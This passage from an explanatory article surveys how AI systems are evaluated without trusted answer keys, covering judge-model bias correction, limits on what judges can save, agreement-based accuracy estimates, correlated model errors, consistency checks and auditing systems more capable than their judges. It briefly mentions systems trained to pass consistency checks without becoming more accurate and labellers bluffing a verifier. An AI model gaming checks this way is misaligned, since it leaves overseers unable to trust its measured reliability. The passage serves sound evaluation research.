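The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, shows the cause. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Dividing by a small number also magnifies any mistake in the error rates. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overestimated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

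An evaluator could have found the problem in biology by checking the judge's error rates for each model. The same check was little help in mathematics, where the judge's error rates for the two models did not differ significantly. The models were practically tied, yet Rogan–Gladen with shared rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind. PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference.

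Fiedler therefore recommends auditing a sample from each system and reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each, with confidence intervals. A report should also state whether its scores are raw or corrected and which sources of random variation its intervals cover. If the judge is poor, he advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a method that gives a better-looking number.

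### How much labelling a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. If the audit is random and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, no unbiased method can give a more precise estimate than auditing 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many answers without the judge, even with infinitely many of the judge's verdicts. PPI++ reaches this limit. In the example with 200 audited answers, ρ² is 0.48, so the estimate can be at most as precise as one from about 385 audited answers alone.

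Their main theorem concerns a judge whose verdicts are right no more often than the system's answers are. In that case ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best double the value of the audit. To see why, suppose a system gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and a judge makes 50 mistakes in marking them:

| Wrong answers rejected, of 50 | Right answers rejected, of 950 | Agreement with correct verdicts | Value of each audited answer |
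|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 95% | 1.9 |
| 25 | 25 | 95% | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 1.0 |

Even in the best case, half of the judge's rejections are false alarms. In the worst case, the judge passes everything and so catches no errors, yet it still agrees with the correct verdict 95% of the time. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how much auditing a judge can save.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for real judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses. With yes-or-no verdicts, the limit stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the limit slightly, but it was still below two when the system was better than the judge.

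The theorem doesn't apply where judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from 2 to 20. For example, checking a sudoku solution is far easier than finding one, so a weak judge can be very useful there.

Using a weaker model's unaudited answers as the key can reverse a ranking. Suppose the weaker model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. System A is right on those 80 and 5 others, and system B is right on those 80 and 10 others. When a system and the weaker model are both wrong on a yes-or-no question, they give the same answer. A therefore matches the key on 80 + 15 = 95 questions and B on 80 + 10 = 90, so B gets the lower score even though it is more accurate.

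### Accuracy from agreement alone

An evaluator without even a small audit can try to infer accuracy from how often several judges agree. Suppose three judges answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each is equally likely to be wrong whether the correct answer is yes or no, and their mistakes are independent. Two judges with accuracies *a* and *b* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

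*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Let *x* = 2*a* − 1 and *y* = 2*b* − 1, so that each is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The agreement rate is then (1 + *xy*)/2, so doubling it and subtracting 1 gives *xy*.

Now suppose the first and second judges agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. With *z* for the third judge, this gives

*xy* = 0.48, *xz* = 0.32, *yz* = 0.24.

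Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *x*² = 0.64, so *x* = 0.8. Then *y* = 0.6 and *z* = 0.4, and the judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the evaluator also has to assume that the judges do better than chance.

The calculation avoids the common shortcut of treating the best judge as perfect. Here that shortcut would make the second judge look 74% accurate and the third 66%, because some of the first judge's mistakes would count against them. Walter and Irwig warn of this bias in medicine, where people are tempted to assume that a senior clinician is always right. They cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests had no well-defined gold standard.

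Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for patient records. It allows more than two possible answers and lets each observer have different error rates for different answers. A typical calculation starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate every observer's error rates. It then improves the guess by giving more weight to the better observers. These two steps repeat until the estimates stabilize.

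Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that two tests are enough if doctors use both on two populations with different rates of disease. Each population gives three independent numbers, since the shares of the four possible pairs of results must add to 1. That makes six numbers for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two rates of disease.

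An evaluator could have two judges mark an easy set of questions and a hard one. But the method assumes each judge has the same error rates on both sets, which is false if a judge makes more errors on hard questions.

### What shared errors do to the estimate

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose a fifth of the questions contain a trap that catches all three judges, and the judges are independent on the rest, with the same accuracies as before. The traps lower their true accuracy but raise their agreement:

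| Judge | True accuracy | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First | 72% | 91% |
| Second | 64% | 85% |
| Third | 56% | 78% |

The evaluator wouldn't notice, because three accuracies can be chosen to fit three agreement rates exactly. A fourth judge would help, since four judges produce six agreement rates for only four unknowns, and a poor fit would show that something is wrong. But a good fit wouldn't prove that the judges are independent, because four equally accurate judges who share errors may agree at the same rate in every pair, as independent ones would.

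Language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both marked wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

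Errors in the answer key may account for part of this agreement. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to make the same mistake, and accurate models will do so more often. This could partly explain Kim and colleagues' results on accurate models. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, so 33% is a low baseline. But a plausible wrong option that misleads many models still violates the independence assumption.

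*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but without an answer key, an evaluator can't tell from the votes which dissenting model to believe.

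*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. A high correlation can come from shared skill as well as shared mistakes, because two forecasters who both correctly put the chance of rain at 70% will have identical errors whether it rains or not. Either way, a correlation this high means that asking all three models adds little to asking one.

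People can still use agreement to find suspicious questions. Land and Bikel used the responses of 114 models to estimate each model's ability. For each question, they then tested whether the responses fitted better with stronger models being more likely to give the reference answer or less likely to give it. "Less likely" fitted better for 874 of about 19,000 questions. Of those 874, 81% had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other questions.

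Those percentages depend on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models and may share their mistakes. Land and Bikel's list is a good starting point for human experts, but an evaluator who changed the labels automatically could add the models' shared errors to the answer key.

### Contradictions

Some mistakes can be found without a reference answer. If a system answers yes to "Is this number prime?" and yes to "Does this number have a factor other than 1 and itself?", one of its answers must be wrong. Software testers use a similar idea, called metamorphic testing. A program that calculates sines should give the same result for 20° as for 160°, and a tester can check this without knowing the sine of 20°.

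Suppose an evaluator gives a system 100 statements and their opposites, and asks whether each is true. The system contradicts itself on 12 pairs. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 12 of the 200 answers are wrong and the system's accuracy is at most 94%. In each of the other 88 pairs, the answers are either both right or both wrong, so the system's accuracy could be as low as 6%.

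The same approach works for probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, the two Brier penalties add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Forecasting 50% for both would have given a total penalty of 0.50. The evaluator can therefore tell that the forecasts were worse than they needed to be before anyone knows whether it will rain. Predd and colleagues proved in 2007 that, for a broad class of proper scoring rules, contradictory forecasts always have a consistent alternative that scores better in every outcome.

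In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed checks of this kind for systems that outperform people. They found a chess engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecasts in which sports records got worse over time. An AI system making bail decisions released a defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record. The first two cases break rules of chess or logic, but the third breaks a principle of fairness, so it is an error only if one accepts that principle.

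*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) found that forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores. An evaluator could use this relationship to guess which forecaster is better before the outcomes are known. But the relationship could disappear if developers trained their systems to pass the checks, since a system can become consistent without becoming more accurate.

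de Wynter (2025), in *Labelling Data with Unknown References*, tries to get further with a method called the No-Data Algorithm. A labeller, such as a judge model, claims to know how to label a set of items. A verifier doesn't have the labels but does have a list of yes-or-no criteria that determine them. For each item, the labeller must produce a similar item that should get the same label for the same reasons. The verifier then picks one of two tests at random, checking either that the two items match in the parts that matter to each criterion or that they give the same results on the whole list. de Wynter's proof puts the chance that a labeller can bluff its way through *r* rounds at (1/4)^*r*, or 1.6% for three rounds.

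He tested the method on strings of zeros and ones, with criteria such as whether a string has more than five ones. The label was whatever most of the three criteria indicated:

| Labeller | Rules | Items on which it passed | Accuracy of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | familiar | 100% | 62% |
| o3-mini | familiar | 81% | 98% |
| Decision tree | unfamiliar | 5% | 53% |
| o3-mini | unfamiliar | 28% | 59% |

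The pass rate fell sharply when the labellers didn't know the rules. But it doesn't measure accuracy, because the decision tree passed every time and was wrong on 38% of the strings. De Wynter interprets such a labeller as mistaken but not lying. In another experiment, a decision tree that falsely claimed to know how the criteria combine still passed on 15–17% of familiar items, far more than 1.6%.

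The algorithm replaces the answer key with a complete list of criteria that the verifier can apply without help. In these experiments, a verifier who also knew that each label depended on the majority of the criteria could have labelled every string directly. Nobody has such a list for judging whether medical advice is sound.

### Systems more capable than any judge

Suppose a system answers 99% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the best available auditors answer 95% correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the auditors will agree with the system on 94.1% of the questions and may conclude that it is slightly worse than they are. To correct for their mistakes, they would need to know their error rates on these questions, and measuring those rates would require better auditors.

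The auditors can still put bounds on the system's true accuracy. If they know that at most 5% of their verdicts are wrong, it must be between 89.1% and 99.1%, five percentage points either side of the measured 94.1%. This holds even if they share the system's misconceptions. But Dorner and colleagues prove that the bias can be as large as the judge's error rate in either direction, so two systems' measured scores would have to differ by more than ten points before these auditors could be certain which was better. And if the auditors measured their 5% error rate on questions that people can settle, they are assuming it also holds for harder ones.

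Much tighter limits are possible when people can check answers they couldn't have found themselves. A proof checker can verify a proof that no mathematician could have written, and anyone can check a forecast once the event has happened. If 300 randomly chosen answers all pass a check that never accepts a wrong answer, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the system's error rate on such questions is below 1%, even if the system is far more capable than the evaluator.

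Constructed questions set the same kind of limit, but only for questions constructed in the same way. Consistency checks can show that a system is less reliable than it appears, even when it is more capable than the person checking it. For example, a person who plays chess badly can still see that an engine has given two different evaluations of the same position. But these checks can't show that a system is reliable, because its answers may be consistent and wrong.

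Inference from agreement offers no such protection. The estimate is valid only if the judges' errors are independent, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that errors become more alike as models improve. If three superhuman systems gave the same answer to every question, the formula would put their accuracy at 100%, even if all three had learned the same mistakes.
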